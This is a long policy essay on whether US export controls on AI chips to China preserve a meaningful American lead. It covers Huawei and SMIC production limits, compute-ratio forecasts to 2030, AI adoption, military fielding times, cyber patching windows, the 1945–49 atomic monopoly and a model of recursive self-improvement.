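Huawei designs China's best-selling domestic AI chips, the Ascend series, and the state-backed manufacturer SMIC fabricates most of them. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints its finest circuits with older deep ultraviolet machines, exposing each layer several times. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030. Harithas earlier reported in his CSIS essay that Huawei was aiming for volume production with its own extreme ultraviolet machines by 2027.

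Even the older machines are hard to copy. A Huawei-backed start-up has built a Chinese prototype, but analysts think it will take several years to match ASML in mass production, according to *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* (2026), a report by Taiwan's United Daily News.

SMIC also throws away more of what it makes. The *yield* is the share of chips that work. If defects fall evenly across the silicon,

yield = e^(−a × d),

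where a is the chip's area and d is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would have a yield of 12%. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that SMIC's yields were below 50%, against 90% at TSMC.

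High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit for now. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make the generation that Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them with slower memory and about a third with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. It expects only 240,000 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

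SMIC plans to raise its output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, fivefold in two years to 100,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). More processors won't help much without enough memory, but Epoch expects memory to be less scarce by 2028 and the weakness of Huawei's processors to matter more. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would produce nearly 200 times as much compute. In 2028, Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much.

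### Forecasts of Huawei's output

The main forecasts compare Huawei's yearly compute output with Nvidia's. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) gives a median forecast and a deliberately generous one. Epoch's forecasts are from 2026.

| Forecast | Assumption | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 1 million chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
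| McGuire, high | 2 million chips in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch, all memory sources | 1.5 million chips in 2026 | Under 4% in 2026 |
| Epoch, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | CXMT triples its memory capacity in two years | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |
| Epoch, optimistic | Chinese memory capacity grows 18-fold in four years | In 2030, 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

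*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the US Senate in favour of tighter controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced compute as the United States in 2026. Epoch expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, so Huawei's share would fall unless it doubled its own output every year.

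Banks sound much more optimistic about China, but they are forecasting shares of the Chinese market, which is small because foreign chips can't freely enter it. UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Morgan Stanley forecasts 86% by 2030. Domestic companies could reach 90% while making 1% as much compute as Nvidia.

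Huawei hopes to make up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its coming systems will link up to 100,000, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan says such designs are narrowing the gap with Nvidia, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, and Epoch also considers Huawei most competitive in large systems. But these systems quickly use up Huawei's supply of chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre, equal to half of Epoch's estimate for 2026 production of that chip.

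Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, which often matters more than arithmetic for running a finished model. If it could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would ship 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Denial therefore probably restricts Chinese companies more in training models than in serving users.

### How the compute ratio could change by 2030

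Two illustrative cases show what these forecasts imply. Both assume that at the end of 2026 China has 3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than ChinaTalk's spring count, and the United States has 7.2 times as many. After that, American companies get 72% of Nvidia's output, which reaches 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and stays there, while China gets no more foreign chips.

In the slow case, Huawei makes 1% as much compute as Nvidia each year. In the fast case, it doubles its output every year and reaches 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the middle of Epoch's optimistic range. The months come from the formula with g = 15, before any copying.

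| End of year | Slow case: ratio | Slow case: lead | Fast case: ratio | Fast case: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.2 | 8.7 months | 7.2 | 8.7 months |
| 2027 | 16.1 | 12.3 months | 11.7 | 10.9 months |
| 2028 | 28.6 | 14.9 months | 15.2 | 12.1 months |
| 2029 | 36.5 | 15.9 months | 12.7 | 11.3 months |
| 2030 | 42.0 | 16.6 months | 8.8 | 9.7 months |

The ratio rises until 2028 even in the fast case, because Nvidia's output grows quickly from a much higher base. A seven-month lead lasts beyond 2030 in both cases. A one-year lead does too in the slow case, but in the fast case the ratio is high enough for one only around 2028. Neither case produces a two-year lead unless the leader also keeps its algorithms to itself. At g = 5, a two-year lead requires a ratio of only 25, which the slow case passes in 2028.

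The assumption that Nvidia stops growing after 2028 favours China. If Nvidia did stop growing, frontier progress would slow, so each ratio would correspond to more months than the table gives. The cases also leave out Google's own chips and Huawei's Chinese competitors.

Only some of these months come from denial. If American companies would have four times as much compute in an open market, which was the ratio of spending on AI chips in 2025, denial adds 2.6 months at the end of 2026 and between 5.9 (fast case) and 8.7 (slow case) in 2028. With the higher spending ratio of 9.3, it adds 2.2 to 5 months in 2028, and by 2030 it adds nothing in the fast case. Denial's contribution probably grows for the next two years if few foreign chips get through.

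*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, and finds little evidence that a gap created by controls will last. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but concludes that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese chipmaking. Huawei plans to work around its lack of better chipmaking machines by stacking layers of processor circuits. It expects to use the technique in Ascend chips in 2030, two years after Nvidia. According to Epoch, American controls do not explicitly cover many of the machines needed for stacking.

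### What wears denial down

Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory shortly before the December 2024 controls took effect. Epoch estimates that this stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and will run out in 2026. McGuire says TSMC also illicitly made nearly three million processor dies (pieces of silicon) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's recent production therefore overstates what China can make by itself, and the memory controls may have more effect in 2027 than they have had so far.

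Intermediaries can replace some of what a stockpile provided. Huawei got its TSMC dies through Sophgo, another Chinese company, and brokers still smuggle memory. But Epoch estimates that even if Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could give it, it would produce only 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Smuggling finished Nvidia chips is more useful, because those chips are also better than Huawei's.

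**Licensed sales** could undo denial much faster. The January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200 capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, and required tests by an independent laboratory in the United States and checks on buyers. Washington also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express. It approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October 2026.

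McGuire calculated the effect of sending China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The first batch alone would have given China more compute than it could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so in the slow case above, both batches together would cut the 2028 lead by 4.4 months, from 14.9 to 10.5. A government that allowed sales on that scale would give up at least half of what denial could add to the lead by then.

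Beijing prevented this by restricting H200 imports, because it wants to depend less on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. Feith suggests that some Chinese officials want to force developers to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. China is limiting its own compute for now, but it could change its mind at any time. Letting in the 600,000 chips would shorten the lead by about 0.8 months.

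**Weak enforcement** makes the other channels easier to use. Feith told the Senate that the Commerce Department was on course to add fewer names to its Entity List, the blacklist of foreign buyers, in 2026 than in any year of the past decade. He also described an apparent gap in the rules that had let Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy servers with Blackwell chips until the Bureau issued a statement on 31 May. Enforcement has become stricter since his testimony. The November rule on renting was one change, and Nvidia said on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are.

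### What denial costs

Lost sales are the easiest cost to count. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. Its share of the Chinese AI chip market has since fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2025 the company expected restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule would cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. Nvidia disagreed because it has a backlog of orders from other customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

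Both can be right, because the cost of denial depends on chip supply. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to other buyers what it would have sold to China, so it loses almost nothing. Once supply catches up with demand, it can no longer replace those sales. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market for AI computing to reach as much as $96 billion a year by 2030. If American firms would otherwise have kept half of it, they would lose nearly $50 billion a year in sales, although Beijing's own restrictions would cause part of that loss. Lower revenue could also leave less money for research, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a CSIS study that found no harm to innovation among thirty firms.

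The harm China could do by retaliating is harder to estimate. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which electronics and weapons manufacturers need. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The threat of more such measures can be enough to make American officials give up part of denial. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a listed one. Feith reports that the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

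Allies bear some of the costs too. Feith credits cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 for keeping extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, but complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China other chipmaking tools, undercutting American suppliers. Their governments have reason to resist stricter rules. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for stacking chips, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first six months of 2025 and 45% in the last three, according to Epoch. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt American restrictions and, if necessary, apply American law to foreign products made with American technology. That might bring allied restrictions into line with American ones, but it would lose the United States some goodwill.

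The United States also loses influence over what Chinese developers build on. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has long tied developers to its chips. DeepSeek instead optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and software, and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch thinks such cooperation could improve Huawei's software quickly, because developers short of compute have a strong incentive to find and fix its faults. The software remains years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek earlier failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

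Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* warns that other countries could also end up with all-Huawei AI systems. That would be a large loss for American companies, but the shortage of Chinese chips postpones it. United Daily News reported that Xu Zhijun, a senior Huawei executive, said domestic demand far exceeded supply and the company could send only a few test products abroad.

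### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

The best-known version of this argument, from Brookings, is that strict bans give Chinese companies a reason to buy and improve Chinese chips, so the United States should let Nvidia and AMD sell them good chips, though not their best. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a warning from CSIS researchers that Chinese companies will design their products without American parts, which would make the controls less effective over time.

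There is evidence that denial leads China to replace Western chips with its own. Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Huawei now expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 study of American and Chinese firms by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that restrictions appeared to spur domestic substitution.

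Feith replies that Beijing's drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls. The dates support him, since China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 made technological self-reliance a national priority and its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) uses patents to show that Chinese inventors drew increasingly on Chinese science between 2000 and 2025, and that by 2025 they drew on it more than on any other country's. But the study covers science as a whole, so it shows little about AI chips.

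Feith's reply shows that Beijing wanted its own chips before 2022, but Chinese companies still overwhelmingly preferred Nvidia five years after the 2017 plan. The controls gave Huawei customers that government plans had failed to provide, so they probably did speed up China's effort to make its own chips.

For now, however, Huawei doesn't lack customers. It needs memory, better machines and higher yields, and it has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. Controls on tools and memory limit Huawei's supply, while controls on finished chips raise demand for its chips. The extra demand can't increase output much until the supply problems ease, although higher prices give Huawei more money to spend on solving them.

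Selling China more chips now might not weaken its drive for self-sufficiency. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing turned most of them down. McGuire thought an earlier refusal, of the weaker H20, was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but Beijing also has good reason not to rely on American chips after having its supply cut off several times. So we can't infer from these refusals what China would have done without the controls.

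Suppose the controls caused all of China's move from the slow case to the fast one. At the end of 2030 the compute ratio would be 8.8, still above the fourfold ratio that spending implies for an open market, so denial would be adding about 3.5 months to the lead. If Huawei kept doubling its output after that and Nvidia's stayed flat, the ratio would fall below four in 2032, and denial would have made the lead shorter. If the open-market ratio were 9.3, denial would already have shortened the lead by the end of 2030. The self-sufficiency objection is therefore weak for purposes that require a lead in the next three or four years, and much stronger for those that require one in the 2030s.

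## What a lead achieves if it does not compound

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, is less sure that every month counts. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, he imagines both countries reaching AGI six months apart and asks what could happen in those months to put the winner in a categorically different position.

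A lead could compound if the leader's AI speeds up its research. If progress instead stays roughly steady, a follower seven months behind today would still, in 2030, get each new capability seven months after the leader.

If progress stays steady and the length of tasks that AI models can handle keeps doubling every four months, the leader's models can do tasks 2.8 times as long as the follower's with a 6-month lead, 8 times as long with a 12-month lead and 64 times as long with a 24-month lead. The follower eventually reaches the same level, so the lead matters only if the leader can do something in the meantime that has lasting effects.

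Denial also directly affects only one side. American companies finish their next model at about the same time whether or not Chinese companies are short of chips. Any benefit of denial therefore has to come from China having less compute, or from what Americans do while China is delayed.

### Why Jeffrey Ding thinks adoption matters more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-developed argument that a few months at the frontier matter little. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) takes three defining features of these technologies from economic history: they keep improving, they have many different uses across the economy, and they bring their full benefits only when other technologies change to fit them. Screws don't qualify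 because, although nearly every industry uses them, their only use is to fasten things together.

The third feature makes such technologies slow to pay off. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor, which required better machine tools and people who knew how to design the new layout.

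Ding uses three industrial revolutions to argue that the country that spreads a technology most widely becomes the leading economic power, even if others invent more of it. Britain rose first because its many skilled mechanics introduced iron machinery in one trade after another. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals and electrical equipment, but the United States became the largest industrial power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories.

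In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding cites Japan as a warning from the twentieth century. Many commentators expected Japan's lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics to make it the top economy. He says that productivity in the Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with America's, but productivity growth in the industries that used it heavily fell far behind.

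Ding therefore thinks American chip controls rest on the mistaken idea that a country gains technological leadership by monopolising inventions. He would rather the government focused on getting AI into more American firms, above all by training more people to work with it. He is no more confident about China, because he thinks party-led planning is bad at spreading a general technology to small and medium-sized businesses.

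### How far firms have adopted AI

The adoption figures only partly support Ding. Between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Counting firms equally makes adoption look low because most firms are very small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that the firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32% of workers. By October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, according to Census data charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

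Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work by November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors spread much more slowly.

But most of this use is shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives themselves used it for only an hour and a half a week on average, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The survey predates most of this year's models. In an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated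 it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Many firms seem to have adopted AI without reorganising their work around it.

The evidence therefore supports Ding's claim that the gains come late, but not necessarily that they take decades. AI could also speed up its own spread, because a coding agent can do some of the work of rebuilding a firm's software. If better models need less help from skilled staff, a lead at the frontier would also speed up adoption, which would weaken Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it.

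### What months are worth to an economy

A follower that stays m months behind misses m months of whatever AI adds to productivity. If AI raises productivity by p per cent a year, the follower's productivity is about

p × m / 12 per cent

lower than it would be with no lag. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or 0.47% a year. The table adds two higher rates, the last of which would more than double normal American productivity growth.

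| Lag | AI adds 0.47% a year | AI adds 1% a year | AI adds 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (about what denial adds) | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 6 months | 0.23% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 12 months | 0.47% | 1% | 3% |
| 24 months | 0.93% | 2% | 6% |

Even at the highest rate, a three-month lag would set China's economy back by 0.75%, or about two months of growth, which would do little to the balance of economic power. A 24-month lag at that rate would be serious, but the earlier estimates of China's compute make a lag that long unlikely.

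How fast a country spreads a technology can matter much more than a short head start. Suppose one country takes 20 years to spread AI through its economy at a steady rate and another takes 30. After 30 years, the faster country has had the equivalent of 20 years of the full benefit and the slower one 15, a difference of five years. A six-month head start is worth half a year of the full benefit, and a two-year head start is worth two years.

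China has organised its policy around spreading AI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, says that Chinese policymakers want to get AI into manufacturing, health care and public services and are not aiming for AGI. Froman notes that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000, and that a Chinese ministry expected over 60% of large manufacturers to have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025. These figures don't measure the use of advanced models, and the adoption figure is an official estimate with a loose definition. But they suggest that China could gain more from slightly worse models than the United States gains from better ones.

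A lead can also bring in customers abroad, though price often matters more to them than a few months' advantage in quality. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, Chan reports, and Airbnb's chief executive calls the model fast, capable and inexpensive. Anthropic wants a longer lead but concedes in *2028* (2026) that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

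### Counting AI workers instead of months

Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, accepts much of this and still supports the controls. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that China would probably match American models that year, which did not happen. He also argued that a match would not be decisive, because the United States could run many more copies of its models.

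He asks readers to think of AI systems as remote employees whom they never meet. Each needs a certain amount of compute to work, so

number of AI workers = compute available for running models / compute per worker.

If two countries have equally good and equally efficient models, and use the same share of their compute to run them, the ratio between their AI workforces equals the ratio between their stocks of compute. That ratio doesn't depend on the lead in months. A country with the same models and a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the AI workers to put into drug discovery, logistics or research. Heim compares such a country to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still make one excellent product but can't make many of them, and has higher costs per unit.

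Denial seems to achieve more when measured in AI workers than in months of lead. In the earlier calculation, controls raised the compute ratio from 4 to 7.2, which added only 2.6 months to the lead. The same increase cuts the number of AI workers China can run by 44%. The lead in months grows with the logarithm of the ratio, while the workforce shrinks in proportion to the compute lost. If tighter controls raised the ratio to 11, a figure Anthropic cites from another study, China would lose a third of its remaining AI workers but fall less than two more months behind.

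The exact ratio of American to Chinese compute is uncertain. Heim says the United States has roughly ten times China's compute, but the chart in his essay shows the United States with 77% of the total and China with 12%, a ratio of 6.4. American data centres also serve customers in many other countries, so not all of that compute is used by the American economy. But China has about four times as many people, so at a ratio of 7.2 the United States has nearly thirty times as much compute per person.

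One objection is that cheaper models need less compute. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Diana Choyleva of the consultancy Enodo Economics makes the case for China's approach. She cites an average cost of $0.03 per benchmark test for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, against $3.16 for Claude Fable 5, and argues that wide adoption requires a dependable supply of chips that are merely good enough. Many of the uses she has in mind are mundane, such as a robot that vaccinates pigs on a farm in Hebei. Such uses need little compute, so denial hardly affects them.

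Efficient models don't remove the compute shortage, though. American companies can also use small models, including downloaded Chinese ones, so efficiency raises the number of AI workers on both sides and leaves the ratio roughly unchanged. Choyleva herself reports that demand for Kimi K3 pushed Moonshot's computing capacity close to its limit within 48 hours.

A more serious doubt is whether businesses can absorb all these AI workers. As long as executives use AI for only an hour and a half a week, a country could have ten times the compute and get little more out of it. Heim's argument becomes stronger as AI systems start to do whole jobs with little supervision. Until then, a shortage of skilled people and well-organised firms may limit the benefit more than a shortage of chips, as Ding would predict.

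Ding and Heim disagree less than they seem to. Ding objects to hoarding inventions, while Heim wants to deny China the chips it needs to use AI widely, much as a country needs power stations to electrify its economy. But if AI spreads slowly, denial has to last many years to have much effect on China's use of it, and the last section's forecasts suggest that China's domestic chips could erode much of that effect in the 2030s.

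### How long armed forces take to use a better model

For military purposes, a lead has to outlast the time it takes to turn a better model into something useful and then use it. If fielding takes F months and using the capability to lasting effect takes U months, a lead of m months passes the test when

m > F + U.

This is a strict test, because it assumes that the rival can blunt the capability as soon as it has an equally good model. If the rival also needs time, F′ months, to field the capability, the leader has it to itself for m + F′ − F months. The leader therefore keeps its full lead if both armed forces are equally slow, but loses the whole benefit of a 12-month lead if it takes a year longer than its rival to field new equipment.

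Major weapons fail the strict test by a wide margin. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in July 2015. For a programme that takes nearly 14 years, an AI lead of 6, 12 or even 24 months matters less than ordinary procurement delays. AI might shorten the design work, but an armed force still has to build, test and buy the aircraft and train people to fly it.

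General technologies also spread slowly through armed forces. Ding and Dafoe studied electricity, which armies and navies took many decades to adopt for wireless, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but being first did them little good because the country's weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of military electrification. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

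This history also counts against the sceptics. Ding and Dafoe argue that general technologies spread slowly, which favours countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. The common view is that they spread quickly and so let weaker powers catch up. If Ding and Dafoe are right, chip denial could give the United States a lasting military advantage by holding back China's AI industry as a whole, even if the two countries' best models were only months apart.

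Militaries can deploy software much faster. Anthropic claims that a regime with a new capability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms of drones can field it in "weeks, not years". It says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but not how long that took to set up. Weeks seems plausible for updating drones that an army already owns, if its commanders already trust the software, but is too optimistic for an army that has to buy the drones first.

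When fielding takes weeks, a 6-month lead easily passes the test. The advantage is then permanent but limited. The leader's drones always run software six months newer than its rival's, but the leader can exploit this only if a war comes while the difference is large enough to decide battles. A 12-month or 24-month lead makes that more likely, since the leader would have more new capabilities that its rival lacks.

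### The Mythos patching window

Cyber defence is the clearest example of how a lead of months can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them into attacks by itself. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. A year at that rate would equal nearly 20 years of fixing at the 2025 pace.

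They probably couldn't, because the easiest flaws are found first and some bugs matter much more than others. Firefox is also a favourable case, since browsers update themselves and have expert security teams. A hospital or a water company may run old equipment that it can't switch off for an update, and often depends on a supplier to write the fix.

Defenders have until the rival gets an equally good model to fix their flaws. The Chinese trend line described earlier reaches Mythos Preview's general score about 11 months after that model's release, though the wait could be shorter or longer for cyber skills alone. Suppose denial accounts for about three of those months, so the window would otherwise have been eight. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share still open after w months is 2^(−w/h).

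| Time to fix half of the flaws | Still open after 8 months | Still open after 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 4 months | 25% | 15% |
| 24 months | 79% | 73% |

The repair times are invented, but they illustrate where compute denial helps. Organisations that patch within weeks are nearly safe after eight months and gain almost nothing from three more. Very slow ones are still exposed after eleven months. Those in between gain the most. A government could help many of the slow ones more by paying for faster repairs than by extending the lead.

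If leads don't compound, defenders get a new window each time a better model appears. A short but durable lead is therefore useful for defence, as long as defenders have access to the model and can patch within that window. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June, Anthropic initially shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A lead held that way gives defenders outside the company no time to patch.

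### First access to a new offensive tool

The best argument that a lead of months is enough concerns cyberattacks, which take weeks to prepare and can have effects that last far longer than the flaw that made them possible. An intruder who has stolen a network's passwords and hidden another way in can stay after the owner installs the patch, and stolen plans cannot be taken back. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. One Chinese analyst saw China as the vulnerable side, and compared its position to sharpening swords against a Gatling gun.

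In the fielding test, F and U are each perhaps a month or two, so a lead of three or four months would be enough. A second year of lead would allow more operations, but most of the damage comes in the first few months.

If a lead does not compound, the usual view is that the rival will soon have the same tool. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was near: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Axios connects the warning to the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models. The Japanese company Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra matches Mythos by switching between models already on the market. The company is describing its own product, but if the claim is even partly true, someone could assemble a dangerous capability without training a frontier model,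 and chip denial would do little to prevent it.

Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, criminals and other governments can also download them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall them. So when China matches an American cyber capability, everyone else may get it at the same time. This shortens the American lead, but it also makes each month of delay more valuable, because the delay holds off every other attacker as well as China. It is unclear how often Chinese developers will release such models. Anthropic says they seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. But Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, and Xi Jinping committed Beijing to open-source models at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to The Business Times' *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*.

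If a lead of three or four months is enough, the United States would probably have it without chip controls. This further weakens the first-access argument for them. The measured lead is about seven months, and denial probably accounts for two or three of those. An attacker needs only to be first, and denial changes who is first only if a Chinese developer would otherwise have been.

American analysts date Chinese models by their public release and can't see what Chinese developers hold back. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models it hasn't released. A government unsure of its lead could reasonably treat compute denial as insurance against losing it in one dangerous capability. That insurance is more valuable in cyber operations than in the economy, where being a few months late does little harm.

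### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States has had a lead of this kind before. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. For those 49 months, twice the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made.

The United States got less from its atomic monopoly than one might expect. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, though they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Western allies got round the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

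One reason was that the United States had few bombs. According to declassified American figures, it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. By the time it had 170, in 1949, the monopoly was ending. Another reason was that American leaders did not want to destroy Soviet cities over Berlin or Prague, and Soviet leaders could guess this. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

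The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred Stalin from attacking Western Europe, and it may have given Western governments the confidence to found NATO in April 1949. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, just as nobody can observe how large the AI lead would be without chip controls.

An AI lead would be more useful than the American atomic monopoly in some ways and less useful in others. A developer can copy a model at once, so a leader with plenty of chips would not wait years for a useful stockpile. The quantity of compute therefore matters as well as the date a capability arrives. Governments already use cyber tools against each other in peacetime, so they would find it easier to use an AI advantage than a bomb. But defenders can patch their networks, while cities had no similar protection against atomic bombs. The atomic monopoly gives little support to Anthropic's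 hope that a lead of 12 to 24 months would let democracies set the rules for AI and give Washington leverage over Beijing, because four years of a more frightening advantage did not get the Soviet Union to agree to American terms.

American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American project, tested one the following month.

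## Whether a lead compounds when AI does AI research

A lead compounds only if better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and most of the dispute is about how strong this feedback is.

### How a fixed lead can become a growing advantage

At a steady pace of progress, a six-month lead gives the same 2.8-fold advantage now and in ten years. But if each doubling of capability speeds up the next, so that the first takes eight months, the second four, the third two and so on, all the doublings fit into sixteen months. Capability then becomes infinite, in theory, at a fixed date. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "intelligence explosion" only for this extreme case.

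Let T be the number of months the leader has left before that date and m its lead in months. Let k be the strength of the acceleration, so that each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before. If the follower takes the same path m months later, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = ((T + m) / T)^(1/k).

In the example above, k is 1 because each doubling takes half as long as the last. The table shows what a six-month lead is worth in that case and under a milder acceleration, in which each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last.

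| Leader's time left | Advantage, k = 1 | Advantage, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 7 times | 49 times |
| A quarter of a month | 25 times | 625 times |

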